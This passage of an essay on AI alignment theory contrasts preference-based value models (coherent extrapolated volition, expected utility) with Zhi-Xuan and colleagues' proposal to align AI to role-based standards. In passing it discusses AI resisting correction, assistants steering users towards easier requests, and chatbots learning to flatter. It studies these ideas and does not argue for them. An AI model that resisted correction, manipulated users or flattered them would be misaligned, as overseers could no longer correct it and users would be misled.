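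Yudkowsky holds that there is a truth about what we want, and that somebody could in principle recover it. He has tried to describe it informally as *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and were more the people they wished to be. He says we wouldn't need this idea if people had a utility function and we knew it. He also thinks training an AI to pursue this truth would be much harder than training it to accept correction. Arbital adds that the idea doesn't look like anything we could write as a simple function of what an AI observes.

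Assuming that human values fit a utility function does little harm in an argument that an AI design fails. If the AI would resist correction even under that assumption, dropping the assumption is unlikely to fix the design. However, Arbital's argument about an AI that can never resolve its uncertainty also assumes something about how the AI chooses. The AI must average over the remaining possibilities, which it can do only if it puts them all on a common scale. An AI that left some outcomes unranked would have no such average to maximise.

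When preferences depend on the path a person's life takes, it is also less clear what there is to recover. The young islander could come to love farming or town life, depending on how she spends her summer. She might learn every fact about both lives in spring and still prefer neither until she had lived one. It might still be true that she wants to choose freely, and that she would be content with either life but furious if somebody tricked her into one. But an AI couldn't tell from this which life to give her. So someone can agree with Yudkowsky that people aren't simply inventing their values as they go, and still doubt that the whole truth about those values fits into one ranking.

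### Roles instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that researchers should stop treating preferences as the basis of alignment. They call the view they reject *preferentism*, and describe it as a cluster of four theses:

- People's behaviour is well modelled as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and researchers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
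- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Against the first thesis, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences come from reasons and values, which a ranking leaves out. The runner prefers a medal she won to one she bought because she values achievement. Someone who knows her reason can predict that she won't want a bought degree either, but nobody could learn this from a list of her choices about medals. They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as she can, and finally chooses. The second stage may leave some options unranked. For example, she may be unable to rank a democracy where she risks severe poverty against a country that offers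 material security but no political freedom, without finding them equally good.

They also object that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. A cruel person could use it to be cruel more efficiently. They don't think we can repair the third thesis by having an AI serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. That works when a preference changes because someone has learned something, but a preference that changes through drift, an act of will or an experience like parenthood needn't be better informed than the one it replaced.

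Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that fit its social role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, whatever its user prefers at the moment. Such standards can easily cover how an outcome comes about. For example, they might allow a music service to recommend opera openly but forbid it to slip opera into a playlist secretly. That rule would settle much of Nina's case without anyone having to decide which of her tastes counts.

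The negotiators' judgements are also shaped by their histories. In a town where girls have never gone to university, the townspeople might sincerely agree that a good school assistant should never suggest it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to avoid some problems of this kind with methods that look for principles people could accept as fair, but people brought up in that town would still have to judge what was fair. Agreed standards don't remove the problem that preferences depend on history, but they do make the argument public, so the girls can take part in it.

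It is also uncertain how well standards would constrain a very capable AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep most systems limited, like tools that do one job and stop. For assistants that work across many tasks, they adapt Thornley's proposal by replacing lengths of history with sequences of instructions, so the assistant has no reason to steer its user towards easier requests. They admit nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. They don't claim that an AI that maximises expected utility could never be safe. They describe their paper as a broad review and research agenda in which they do not argue decisively for any one claim.

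Several later works develop the same criticism. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value" for aligning institutions along with AI. A thick concept, such as honesty or health, both describes and evaluates something, whereas calling it "preferred" only ranks it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in its case against training chatbots simply on human ratings, which it says often teaches them to flatter. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the assumption that aligning a machine with people's preferences also aligns it with their values.

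*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) comes closest to the problem of history. It says current methods for training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging. A music app that treated Nina's tastes as fixed after she rated opera poorly in January would still rank it low in December, when she had come to love it.

### Utility theory and Newton's gravity

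In the 2025 discussion, defenders of expected utility mostly argued that it was the best theory available. One of them compared rejecting its conclusions about AI to rejecting a prediction of Newton's theory of gravity because physicists have found flaws in the theory. He said the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms had already proved useful in economics and game theory.

Another commenter answered that we know very precisely where Newton's theory works and can prove it when the theory fails. People, animals and language models all depart from utility maximisation every day, and no simple rule predicts when they will. A third pointed out that the axioms assume thinking takes no time or effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about preferences that are too hard to compute. Someone could prefer road networks that let a lorry visit every town without driving more than a certain distance,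 but on a large map she might never work out which networks do.

The comparison with Newton would be more convincing if somebody had worked out where utility models stop being reliable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a rough start by accepting a single reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh all their values against one another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or checking maths homework. These tasks are also usually short, so a person's preferences change little between asking for the result and judging it, whereas a year of going to the opera can change them considerably.
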